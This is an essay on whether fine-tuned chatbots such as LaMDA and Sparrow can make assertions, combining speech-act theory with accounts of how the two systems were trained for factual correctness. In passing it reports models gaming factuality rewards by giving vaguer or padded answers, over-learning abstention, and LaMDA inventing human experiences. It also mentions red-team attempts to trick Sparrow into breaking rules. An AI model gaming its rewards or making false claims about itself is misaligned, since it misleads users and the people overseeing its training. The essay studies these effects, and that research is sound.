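# Whether fine-tuned chatbots such as LaMDA and Sparrow can make assertions

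## Assertion, language models and the question

To assert something is to put it forward as true, as a teacher does when she tells her class, "Canberra is the capital of Australia." But producing that sentence does not always amount to asserting it. A pupil who reads it aloud from a worksheet to practise his pronunciation does not assert it, even though it is true and he probably understands it. Neither do ants that happen to leave a trail in the shape of its letters as they cross a patch of sand. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot, a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary language, makes an assertion when it prints the sentence on a screen.

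Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss a similar set of cases, with N'Djamena and Chad in place of Canberra and Australia. Their ants do not understand what they spell and do not intend to produce speech, so they are not even saying anything. Somebody who utters the sentence to test a microphone understands it but still asserts nothing, so meaningful words are not enough for assertion. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the comparison with ants for a narrower question, whether the word "Canberra" in a program's output refers to the city or is just a string of letters. Even if the word does refer to the city, that would not settle whether the program asserts anything, because the pupil's "Canberra" refers to the city too.

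The teacher differs from the pupil in performing a speech act, which is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or warning. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished three layers in an utterance. The teacher utters words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act). In doing so, she tells the class something (the illocutionary act, which is what "speech act" usually means). She may also convince them by saying it (the perlocutionary act), which depends on how they react. The pupil with the worksheet performs only the locutionary act.

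The wording of a sentence alone does not show which speech act a speaker has performed, or whether they have performed one at all. Gottlob Frege noticed that a sentence can occur inside another without anyone asserting it. For example, a person who says "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, the embassies are probably there" has not claimed that Canberra is the capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* separates the surface properties by which competent speakers recognise assertions, such as the indicative mood, from the deeper properties that make them assertions. A chatbot's answer has all the surface properties, so the dispute is over the deeper ones.

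### Accounts of assertion

Paul Grice's 1957 work on meaning yields an account of assertion based on the speaker's intentions. On this account, a teacher who asserts that Canberra is the capital of Australia intends her pupils to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe her partly because they recognise it. The account requires speakers to have complex intentions, and it has trouble with someone who keeps repeating a claim with no hope of convincing anybody, yet still seems to be asserting it.

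Robert Stalnaker described assertion by its effect on the common ground, the assumptions that people in a conversation share. When they accept an assertion, its content is added to the common ground. For example, pupils who accept that Canberra is the capital of Australia rule out every possible world in which Sydney or Melbourne is the capital. However, supposing something for the sake of argument has the same effect, so this effect doesn't distinguish assertions from suppositions.

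Timothy Williamson's account of assertion is based on a rule, or norm, that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that he takes this rule to be constitutive of asserting, much as the rules of chess are constitutive of chess. An utterance is an assertion because the rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker follows the rule, so a teacher who guesses still makes an assertion, though an improper one. Other philosophers also define assertion by a constitutive rule, but require truth, justification or belief instead of knowledge.

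Robert Brandom emphasizes the consequences of asserting. A speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it against reasonable challenges and entitles hearers to claim whatever follows from it. C. S. Peirce and, much later, William Alston emphasize the speaker's liability to blame if the claim turns out false.

The remaining family of accounts explains assertion by its function. In *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, Graham (2019) takes a thing's proper function to be a beneficial effect that helps explain why the thing persists. Assertion persists because hearers benefit from true information and speakers benefit from influencing what hearers believe. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that the function of assertion is to generate knowledge in hearers, and they connect this function with Williamson's rule.

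Whether a chatbot can make assertions may depend on which of these accounts is right, and philosophers had not agreed on one before chatbots appeared. Grice's conditions require intentions about other people's beliefs, and it is far from obvious that a chatbot has any. A function looks much easier to have, since hearts and thermometers have functions without having intentions. Commitment and liability fall somewhere in between. A chatbot will often defend its answer when a user challenges it, but it is less clear that anything is at stake for it when the defence fails.

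### How a language model comes to answer questions

Chatbots such as LaMDA and Sparrow are neural networks, which perform many simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain how programmers train such a network through the example of an invented credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. The programmers feed it an old case and measure its error, which is the difference between its output and the score a human assessor gave at the time. The program then calculates which small changes to its weights would have reduced the error, makes them, and repeats the process with the next case. SmartCredit scores credit only because the programmers measured its error against credit scores, and with other data the same network might have predicted people's favourite films.

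A language model is a network trained on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage that begins "The capital of Australia is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training program checks the piece that actually followed. If that was "Canberra", a standard measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to "Canberra". The error is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9, so adjusting the network to reduce the error raises p. A pre-trained model is a language model that has had only this training. To produce text, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the step.

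This measure of error depends only on the text, not on which city is actually Australia's capital. If the passage comes from a forum post by someone who thinks the capital is Sydney, the network has a lower error when it gives "Sydney" the higher probability. A pre-trained model often completes factual passages correctly because true sentences are common enough in the text, but it does so by predicting what people tend to write. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common too.

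Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller set of examples or ratings to change how it responds. In the simplest version, people write good answers to sample questions, and developers train the network on those answers with the same measure of error as before. Another version, training on human feedback, uses people's ratings of answers, or their choices between answers, to decide which outputs become more likely. Developers can use the ratings directly by training the network on the answers that people rated highly.

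Alternatively, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. A common form of reward model gives each answer a score, r, and treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent; if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88 per cent. The developers fit the scores to many real choices. Then the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this way, a few thousand human judgements can shape replies to questions that no rater saw.

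The effect of fine-tuning depends on what the developers ask people to judge. They may ask which answer is friendlier or less likely to cause harm, or whether an answer is true or supported by evidence. "Fine-tuning for correctness" here means any method of training that favours answers judged true or supported by evidence.

The test cases are two dialogue systems from 2022, Google's LaMDA and Sparrow, from its sister company DeepMind. The developers of both used human ratings to train them to favour answers supported by outside sources. Google built the first public version of its Bard chatbot on LaMDA in 2023 and replaced it with a newer model within months, while DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public. Later developers kept human feedback as a part of training, so an argument that rests on this kind of training is not limited to these two systems.

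### Butlin and Viebahn's thesis

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity is capable of assertion only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function when its purpose is to represent how things are, so that a false output is a failure of whatever produced it. A thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a 25-degree room has failed in this sense, but a pre-trained model that completes the forum post with "Sydney" has not, because it has predicted the text well. A sanction is a penalty that hearers impose on a speaker for breaking a norm of assertion, usually a loss of credibility. The class that catches its teacher in several mistakes stops taking her word for things, which is bad for her. Butlin and Viebahn derive the requirement about sanctions from the nature of assertion as a social practice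 with norms, which places them close to Peirce and Alston, whereas the requirement about descriptive functions has more in common with Graham's approach.

Under these two requirements, pre-trained models do not assert, because their outputs lack descriptive functions. Models fine-tuned for correctness or for groundedness (the LaMDA project's measure of how far authoritative outside sources support a response's claims) may produce outputs with descriptive functions. They still do not assert, because nobody can sanction them; on Butlin and Viebahn's view, a loss of credibility is not bad for the chatbot itself.

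Butlin and Viebahn leave open whether fine-tuning gives a chatbot's outputs a descriptive function. Their conclusion does not depend on it, since the lack of sanctions is enough by itself to rule out assertion. A critic who wants to show that fine-tuned chatbots do assert must either find something that counts as a sanction on a chatbot or deny that assertion requires sanctions. Even then, the critic would not have shown that chatbots assert, because descriptive function and sanctions are only necessary conditions. A chatbot that met both might lack something else that assertion needs, such as understanding or intention.

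The thesis concerns what the chatbot itself does. A company may still make assertions through a chatbot, much as it does through a spokesperson, and Butlin and Viebahn consider these proxy assertions separately.

Much ordinary talk about chatbots seems to assume that they can make assertions. People complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it gives a false answer to a factual question, but not when it includes a falsehood in a short story they asked for. As Williams and Bayne point out, this complaint presupposes that some outputs present things as facts and others do not. This does not prove that chatbots make assertions, since people also say that a fuel gauge is "lying", but anyone who denies that chatbots can assert things should have another explanation of the contrast.

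A person who makes a false claim can be held responsible for it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies for somebody else does not make anyone responsible for what they produce. He concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all, and people are badly mistaken about what their output is, or the notion of responsibility has to become broader.

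The question of whether chatbots can make assertions is easily confused with the question of whether they are conscious. LaMDA is best known for claims that it was sentient, which Shardlow and Przybyła discuss in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* along with similar claims about ChatGPT. Consciousness is not sufficient for assertion, since a dog is presumably conscious but asserts nothing. It is harder to say whether consciousness is necessary. Most of the accounts above do not mention it, but it could matter indirectly. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a loss of credibility could be bad for a system only if the system were conscious, probably, or else cared about some properties of itself or its surroundings. Consciousness would then be one possible way of becoming open to sanctions, which is a much smaller role than it had in the public debate.

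Whether a chatbot's answers are reliable is a separate question from whether it can make assertions. Liars and careless people make assertions, and so do people who are wrong through bad luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, not knowing that burglars have just taken it. His claim is false, but it is still an assertion, and on many views a proper one. A good thermometer is nearly always right but asserts nothing. So reducing a chatbot's false answers would make it more useful without making it an asserter, and its remaining false answers would not show that it does not make assertions.

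## How LaMDA and Sparrow were trained to give correct answers

On Butlin and Viebahn's account, whether a chatbot's answers have a descriptive function depends on what its fine-tuning favoured. The developers of LaMDA and Sparrow wanted true answers, but a training program can't directly check whether an answer is true. It needs examples or scores, which in both projects came from people who did specific tasks with individual replies. The two teams used different tasks and applied the results in different ways.

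### LaMDA's pre-training and ratings

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) started with a pre-trained model whose largest version has 137 billion weights. They trained it on 1.56 trillion words of text, half from conversations on public forums and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. To answer a user, the pre-trained model generated 16 candidate replies, and the program picked one based on its probability and length.

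Because this model had only learned to predict text, its replies could read like forum posts. When somebody asked it for fun facts about lizards, it produced a reply about having kept two bearded dragons as pets for years.

The researchers set out to improve what they called LaMDA's quality, safety and groundedness. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post announcing the project, says that a dialogue model should avoid factual statements that external sources do not support. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, supplied most of the ratings.

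Quality has three parts. A reply is sensible if it makes sense in the conversation, specific if it would not fit just as well in dozens of other conversations, and interesting if it is likely to catch someone's attention. "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision" but not a specific one. Five crowdworkers judged each reply, and it counted as sensible if at least three said it made sense. They were told to mark a reply as not making sense if anything about it seemed off, for example if it was "factually wrong". So the quality ratings already depended partly on whether replies seemed true, although the crowdworkers were told to judge this by common sense rather than look anything up.

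The safety ratings were mostly about harm and bias, but they also covered some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and claims that contradict a well-established scientific consensus. Crowdworkers marked 1,260 of about 48,000 replies as misinformation.

Groundedness is a percentage with an exact definition. Thoppilan and colleagues take all the responses that contain claims about the external world and ask what share of them authoritative external sources can support:

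groundedness = responses with supported claims / responses with claims about the world

A related measure, informativeness, is the percentage of all responses that contain claims supported by sources. For example, if 60 out of 100 responses contain claims about the world and sources support the claims in 45 of those, groundedness is 75 per cent and informativeness is 45 per cent. A chatbot could raise its groundedness by making only a few safe claims and otherwise replying "That's a great idea", but this would lower its informativeness.

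The definition leaves out what a chatbot says about itself. Crowdworkers did not have to check a reply such as "I baked three cakes last week", because the researchers treated it as part of an improvised persona. This exempts a lot of conversation. When somebody asked the fine-tuned LaMDA whether it had ever bullied anyone, it said it had insulted a girl's hair in first grade, and it apologised to her by name. LaMDA was never in first grade, but this reply does not lower its groundedness.

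The instructions for rating groundedness are worded differently from its definition. Crowdworkers had to judge whether the response was "factually correct" and verify every factual claim with a search tool. If the response contained anything that was not the general consensus in the search results, they had to answer no. In practice, a grounded response is one that agrees with the search results. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, but they value it partly because users can then judge a response by the reliability of its source.

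### How LaMDA chose and revised a reply

LaMDA's developers fine-tuned a single network both to write replies and to predict how people would rate them. Each training example for predicting ratings contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a rating. The training program measured the network's error only on the rating.

In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies and predicted the ratings of each. The program threw out any candidate whose predicted safety was too low and ranked the rest by

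3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where P is the predicted probability that people would give the reply that rating. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2, and another has 0.75, 0.9 and 0.6. The first scores 3.55 and the second scores 3.75, so the program picks the second, even though it is more likely to strike people as wrong or confused. The triple weight on sensibleness makes this kind of result less common but does not prevent it.

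The researchers also used the predicted ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pre-training text down to 800,000 that looked safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They then trained LaMDA to produce replies like these.

None of this gives LaMDA information beyond what its weights retain from training, so the last stage of fine-tuning taught it to consult a calculator, a translator and a search system. Crowdworkers talked to LaMDA, or read earlier conversations, and decided whether each of its statements made a claim that needed checking. They skipped claims about LaMDA's persona and matters of common sense. For the remaining claims, they queried the same tools that LaMDA would later use, then rewrote the statements to fit what they found and added links to their sources.

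LaMDA learned to imitate both steps. In the paper's simplest example, the draft reply gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The network writes a query about his age, the search system returns 35, and the network writes a new reply with the correct age. It may also write more queries before the new reply, up to a fixed limit.

In a longer example, a user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and its draft included the claim that she was among the artists who inspired Miró. This is hardly possible, because Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came after the decades in which Miró was active. LaMDA searched twice for the two names together and found nothing about an influence, but one result mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before sculpture. The final reply left out the claim about Miró and mentioned the flower arrangement, with a link.

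In this stage, LaMDA learned mainly from text that crowdworkers wrote while checking facts. Training scored the network on how well it predicted their queries and rewrites, much as pre-training had scored it on predicting forum posts. People also labelled about 9,000 turns by whether a query or rewrite was correct, and LaMDA learned to predict these labels for use in ranking. This stage did not use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using scores for its own outputs, such as those from a reward model.

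### How much LaMDA improved

To measure groundedness, the researchers gave the models 784 turns of conversation on various topics and had three crowdworkers label each response. The table below shows the results for the largest model. The last column, which is not in the paper, is informativeness divided by groundedness, which by definition is the share of responses that contain claims about the world.

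| Stage of training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Responses with claims about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 57.9% | 41.3% | about 71% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | about 74% |
| After fine-tuning with search (the final LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% | about 85% |

The final LaMDA made claims about the world more often than the pre-trained model did, but the share of all responses that contained unsupported claims fell from about 30 per cent to about 23 per cent. Its higher groundedness was therefore not the result of making fewer claims.

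About two-thirds of the gain in groundedness came before LaMDA learned to search. This may be because crowdworkers had been giving factually wrong replies lower ratings for sensibleness, although the researchers did not test this. Training mattered more than size, as a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights scored 64.6 per cent for groundedness, higher than the pre-trained model with 137 billion.

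Thoppilan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write responses to the same conversations. LaMDA's responses were more informative than those the crowdworkers wrote without search tools, but much less informative than those they wrote with search tools. LaMDA's groundedness was also well below the human level. The crowdworkers were a fairly weak standard, since they had little training and no incentive to do especially well.

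A person who had looked up the facts would be unlikely to make some of the remaining errors. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but a few turns later credited him with bringing back moon rock. The researchers concluded that they had made progress only on simple questions of fact.

### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Glaese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow as an information-seeking dialogue agent trained to be more helpful, correct and harmless. They started from Chinchilla, a pre-trained DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and prompted it to continue a text as a conversation. Sparrow could write a search query. A program then sent the query to Google and added a short passage from the results to the conversation, so that Sparrow could draw on it in its reply.

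Raters did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best one. When a reply came with a passage from the web, the raters saw the passage too, so they could compare the reply with the evidence instead of relying on what they already knew. Glaese and colleagues used these choices to train a preference reward model.

The second job was to test whether Sparrow followed rules. Judging whether a reply is good in general means weighing many things at once, so Glaese and colleagues broke good conversation down into a list of rules and asked about each one separately. They asked participants to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and raters judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a second reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule in a conversation. The wording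 of the rule is part of the model's input, so a single network can handle all the rules.

Some of Sparrow's rules concern truth. One requires it to make only plausible statements and avoid obvious falsehoods. Others forbid it to promote conspiracy theories or give an impression of medical expertise. Another forbids it to pretend to have a human identity, so a story about how it insulted a classmate in first grade would break that rule.

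Reinforcement learning used both reward models. Sparrow replied to conversations taken partly from people and partly from its own earlier exchanges, and the training program favoured replies with a high preference score and a low probability of breaking the rules. In use, Sparrow generated several candidate replies, some with evidence from a search and some without, and the reward models helped to choose among them. The choice also determined whether the user saw any evidence.

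Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow on factual questions and had raters judge whether its answers were plausible and supported. An answer is plausible if it is a reasonable reply to the question, and supported if the evidence shown with it is enough to verify it. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters judged its answer both plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time.

An answer can pass both tests and still be false, because the passage itself may be wrong. The researchers therefore checked a sample of answers themselves and found that around 80 per cent were true or mostly true. This figure is a closer measure of truth than the 78 per cent, but the sample was small, and the people who checked it had built the system.

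Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time, less often than with the model that had only been given a prompt. This figure covers all the rules, including those against threats and insults, so it does not measure how often Sparrow made false statements.

### What each system was trained for

| | LaMDA | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged or wrote | Ratings of quality and safety; search queries and corrected replies | Choices of the best reply; judgements on whether Sparrow broke a given rule |
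| How this shaped replies | Imitation of selected conversations, queries and corrections; filtering and ranking by predicted ratings | Reinforcement learning and ranking, both using predicted preferences and predicted rule-breaking |
| Role of search results | Crowdworkers used them to correct LaMDA's drafts | Raters saw them next to Sparrow's replies |
| False claims about being a person | Exempt from checks for groundedness | Against the rules |
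| Main test of factual answers | Groundedness: 73.2% | Supported and plausible: 78% |

The two percentages in the last row are not comparable. Google's crowdworkers ran their own searches to check whether a response was right, while DeepMind's raters judged whether the evidence they were shown supported the answer. The conversations also differed.

The training maximised neither percentage. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to imitate people correcting its drafts, then measured groundedness. Sparrow's training maximised a score that combined predictions of which replies people would prefer and whether they would find a rule broken. Raters who could see the evidence presumably tended to prefer replies that fit it, but they were choosing the best reply overall, and may also have preferred a reply because it was clearer or more helpful.

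The terms used in the two papers can hide these differences. Glaese and colleagues call their general aim "correct", but they ask raters whether an answer is "supported" and "plausible". The LaMDA paper uses "groundedness" for both the aim and the measure, and "factually correct" in the instructions to crowdworkers. Suppose a chatbot finds a travel website that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, and answers "Sydney". The evidence supports the answer, and a rater who knows little about Australia would find it plausible. The answer would fail the groundedness test if the rater searched more widely and found that the consensus is Canberra. If the consensus were wrong too, a false answer could pass all these tests.

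Glaese and colleagues also changed "honest" to "correct" when adapting an influential earlier list of aims for chatbots. Correctness depends on the facts, while honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Raters can use search results to assess correctness, but they cannot see whether a chatbot believes anything.

### Training for correctness in 2025 and 2026

According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind considered Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for use. Methods more recent than those used for LaMDA and Sparrow often replace the human rater with an automatic check, which can score far more answers than people can read.

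The methods below come from published research, mostly on smaller models, and it is hard to know how far they have shaped the chatbots people use. Developers train the leading reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, partly by reinforcement learning. But they have not documented the reward functions, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out.

The simplest automatic check compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes this as the usual reward in existing research, because it is simple and works on a large scale. This reward is best suited to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning for reasoning models concentrates on such tasks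 and often overlooks factual accuracy.

A reward for the final answer also ignores whatever the model wrote on the way to it. A model may reach "Canberra" through several false statements about Australian history and still get full marks. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* therefore adds a check on each sentence of the reasoning, in which another language model judges whether the sentence follows from a body of evidence. *KnowRL* (2025) uses a similar reward. If the reasoning contains M separate factual claims, its factuality score is

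r_fact = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M,

where v is a checker's verdict on a claim, given a source of background knowledge. If the verdict is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, reasoning with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8. The total reward adds this score to one for a correct final answer and another for the right format.

Long answers to open questions are harder to score because there is no single reference answer to compare them with. Automatic fact-checkers usually split such an answer into individual claims, search the web for evidence about each one, and ask a language model whether the evidence supports it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found that training on a factuality score alone can lead the model to give less detailed answers, because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. If detail is also rewarded, the model can pad its answer with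 true statements that have little to do with the question. The paper proposes a reward function designed to avoid both problems.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter rule. A program retrieves documents and checks the model's output against them, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if the whole output is correct. An answer with nine true claims and one false one gets nothing, whereas averaging over the claims would give it 0.9. This reward cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3 reasoning models in open-ended writing by 39.3 per cent without worsening their performance in mathematics, programming or following instructions. The program searches to score a finished reply, unlike LaMDA, which searched before replying.

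Another line of work rewards a model more for admitting ignorance than for giving a false answer. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing never scores lower than abstaining under this reward, and *TruthRL* (2025) found that training with it made abstentions almost disappear. The paper proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering then averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is more than 0 only if p is above one half, so the model does better to abstain when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

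Developers can move this threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a reward with an adjustable value for abstaining. A value of 0.5 would make answering worthwhile only when p is above 0.75. *Honesty over Accuracy* changes the penalty for errors instead. If the penalty is λ for a false answer and zero for abstaining, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.9 when λ is 9. However, the judgment that an answer is false may be mistaken. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that TruthRL's main experiments leave this judgment to another model.

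Rewarding abstention can also cause problems during training. The program often generates a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that early in training a model produces six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average is −0.75, and the abstentions score well above it, so the program makes abstaining more likely. If this happens with many questions, the model may learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) observed this "abstention trap" in experiments with a model from Meta's Llama family and warns that the damage can be irreversible.

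R-Tuning teaches models to express uncertainty without reinforcement learning. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* explains, developers first ask the model a set of questions and record which ones it gets right. They then train it on the reference answers, followed by "I am sure" for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the others. Unlike the reference answer, which is about the world, the added sentence depends on the model's own performance on the question.

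## What fine-tuning does to the function of a model's output

Fine-tuning changed which sentences LaMDA and Sparrow were likely to produce. Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement for a sentence to be an assertion is that it has a descriptive function, which readers can't determine from the sentence alone. They think fine-tuned models may meet this requirement but pre-trained models do not.

### Why assertion would need a descriptive function

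One argument for the requirement is that to assert something is to put it forward as true. A false assertion is therefore defective, even when the speaker is not to blame, as with the man who did not know that burglars had taken his cat. But a sentence can be defective in this way only if it is supposed to match the facts. A sentence in a novel is not defective for being false, and neither is one spoken to test a microphone. So anything that makes assertions must be able to produce sentences that are supposed to match the facts, and such sentences have a descriptive function.

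Liars seem to be a counterexample, because a liar asserts a claim without wanting it to match the facts. A defender of the requirement can reply that the function belongs to the practice of making claims, which survives because people's claims are true often enough to be worth hearing. The liar takes advantage of this practice. Similarly, a fire alarm set off by a prankster does what he wants but fails to fulfill its function of warning people about a fire.

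For this reply to work, however, the descriptive function has to belong to the act of producing the sentence. If a sentence had this function just because English speakers use sentences of its form to describe things, then the pupil's reading practice and the ants' trail would have it too. The pupil produces his sentence to practise his pronunciation, so his act has no descriptive function.

A photocopied sentence may get its function from the person who wrote it. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that most of a language model's sentences can't get a function this way, because they are new and have no human author. If they have a function, it must come from the model's own history or from the people who build and use it.

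### Selected functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain the difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to reproduce. The noise did not help them do so. A thing's selected function is the effect for which some process kept or reinforced it in the past. A weak heart still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as a bad heart.

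Some selected functions are descriptive. One of Millikan's examples is the dance a honeybee performs in the hive after finding nectar. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the flowers relative to the sun, and its duration corresponds to their distance. Other bees fly to the place that fits the dance. Bees still dance because dancing led earlier bees to food when the angle and duration matched the location of the flowers. If a bee's dance fits a spot to the north but the flowers are to the south, the dance has failed, even though the bee has no concept of truth or functions.

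Natural selection can give something a function, and Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback can too, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing it brought food before. Training a neural network resembles this kind of learning, since it strengthens the weights that led to low error or high reward. The selected function of a model's output therefore depends on which effects of earlier outputs explain why the model has its current weights.

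An output has a descriptive function only if its match with the facts is part of what the selecting process favoured. An order has a different kind of function, which is to get somebody to do something, so an order that nobody obeys has failed but is not false.

### Probable answers and correct answers

Suppose a language model is learning from forum posts that contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and 60 per cent of them continue with "Sydney" and 40 per cent with "Canberra". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" the rest, its average error is

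−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The average error is lowest, at about 0.67, when q, the probability the model gives "Sydney", is 0.6. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have an average error of about 2.77, and training would push it back towards "Sydney". So pre-training can make a model less accurate about Australia while working as it should. If the finished model continues a post with "Sydney", it does what its training selected for.

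Suppose developers fine-tune the same model with a reward of 1 for answering "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", and its average reward is 0.4 at first. "Canberra" scores 0.6 above that average and "Sydney" scores 0.4 below it, so the training program makes "Canberra" more likely until the model hardly ever answers "Sydney". This time, the fact that Sydney is not the capital helps explain the model's weights. If the model still occasionally answers "Sydney", it gives an answer that its training selected against, so the false answer counts as the model's own failure.

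Any function that arises in this way extends only as far as the training that produced it. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly limit their argument to areas where the training emphasised factual accuracy. LaMDA's crowdworkers did not check claims about its persona, so a false claim to have baked three cakes last week would not fail the standard of groundedness, whereas a false date for a battle would. The claim about the cakes could still be a failure for Sparrow, because it has a rule against pretending to have a human identity.

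This limit also helps to explain why, as Williams and Bayne point out, people complain of hallucination in factual answers but not in stories. If training favoured truth in answers to factual questions but not in stories, only falsehoods in the answers are failures. People can notice this difference without thinking that the chatbot asserts anything, just as they can notice when a thermometer is wrong.

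### Four producers of one sentence

Fine-tuning typically makes two changes at once. The model begins to respond to a wide range of inputs as a conversational partner, and its training begins to favour correct answers. To see which change matters for descriptive function, one can imagine four producers of the sentence "It is four o'clock in Canberra" when it is five o'clock there.

The first is a pre-trained model continuing a travel diary on a web page. The last line before the model takes over is "I woke from my nap and looked at my watch." The sentence about four o'clock is a likely continuation, and the actual time in Canberra doesn't affect whether the model has predicted the text well.

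The second case is a model that developers have fine-tuned only for style. Raters chose the politest and clearest replies and, as instructed, ignored whether they were true. When a user asks what time it is in Canberra, the model gives the wrong time. A user who misses a phone call as a result has good reason to be annoyed, but the model has produced the kind of reply its training favoured, and that training would not have rewarded a true reply any more.

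The third resembles Sparrow. It searches the web, finds a page that gives the time as five o'clock, and answers that it is four. Its training favoured answers that fit the evidence, so this answer is a failure. If the page had given the wrong time and the chatbot had repeated it, it would be less clear whether the answer was a failure, because it would have been supported but false.

The last is a talking clock that announces the time in Canberra when somebody presses a button. It is an hour slow, so it is a bad clock, at least until somebody resets it.

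| Producer | Responds to a wide range of inputs in conversation | Fails if the sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model continuing a web page | No | No |
| Model tuned only for style | Yes | No |
| Sparrow-like model | Yes | Yes, if its training selected for truth |
| Talking clock | No | Yes |

The style-tuned model shows that learning to converse does not produce a descriptive function. This kind of training alone could produce much of what makes a chatbot seem to assert things, such as answering a question confidently and defending the answer afterwards. The clock has a descriptive function but cannot converse. Hardly anyone thinks it asserts anything, so a descriptive function is not enough for assertion.

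Fine-tuning in practice rarely separates the two changes neatly. Raters will probably mark down an answer they find absurd, even if their job is to judge its tone. LaMDA's crowdworkers, for example, counted factual errors against a reply when judging whether it made sense. So a model that developers describe as tuned for conversation may also have had some training for correctness.

The clock also differs from the models in that it didn't get its function through training. Manufacturers may keep making such clocks because earlier ones told people the time, which would give the design a selected function. A simpler explanation of the clock's function is that its designers intended it to tell the time and its owner uses it for that.

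If the intentions of designers and users can give an output its function, fine-tuning matters less. A company could market the style-tuned model as a source of facts, and its false answers would then fail to do what the company and its customers want. The same would be true of a pre-trained model set up as a reference service. If functions come only from selection, neither model has a descriptive function, however many people rely on it. The two explanations give the same result for the clock and for a Sparrow-like model that people use for information, but different results for a model that everybody treats as accurate even though it wasn't trained for accuracy.

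An argument that relies on selected functions also has odd implications for copies. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. The two networks would answer every question in the same way. Yet they accept that the untrained network's internal states would have no functions, at least at first, because functions depend on history. By the same reasoning, its false answers would not be failures. Such a coincidence will never happen, however. An ordinary copy of Sparrow's weights on another computer exists because of Sparrow's training, so it presumably keeps Sparrow's functions, as a bee's offspring inherit the dance.

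### Does a fine-tuned model still only continue text?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts that fine-tuning makes a fundamental difference. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that someone who asks a language model a question is really asking how a fragment of text might continue, given the statistics of human language. He adds in a note that this holds even if the developers have fine-tuned the model. If he is right, a fine-tuned model that answers "Sydney" may have described human text accurately, just as the pre-trained model did.

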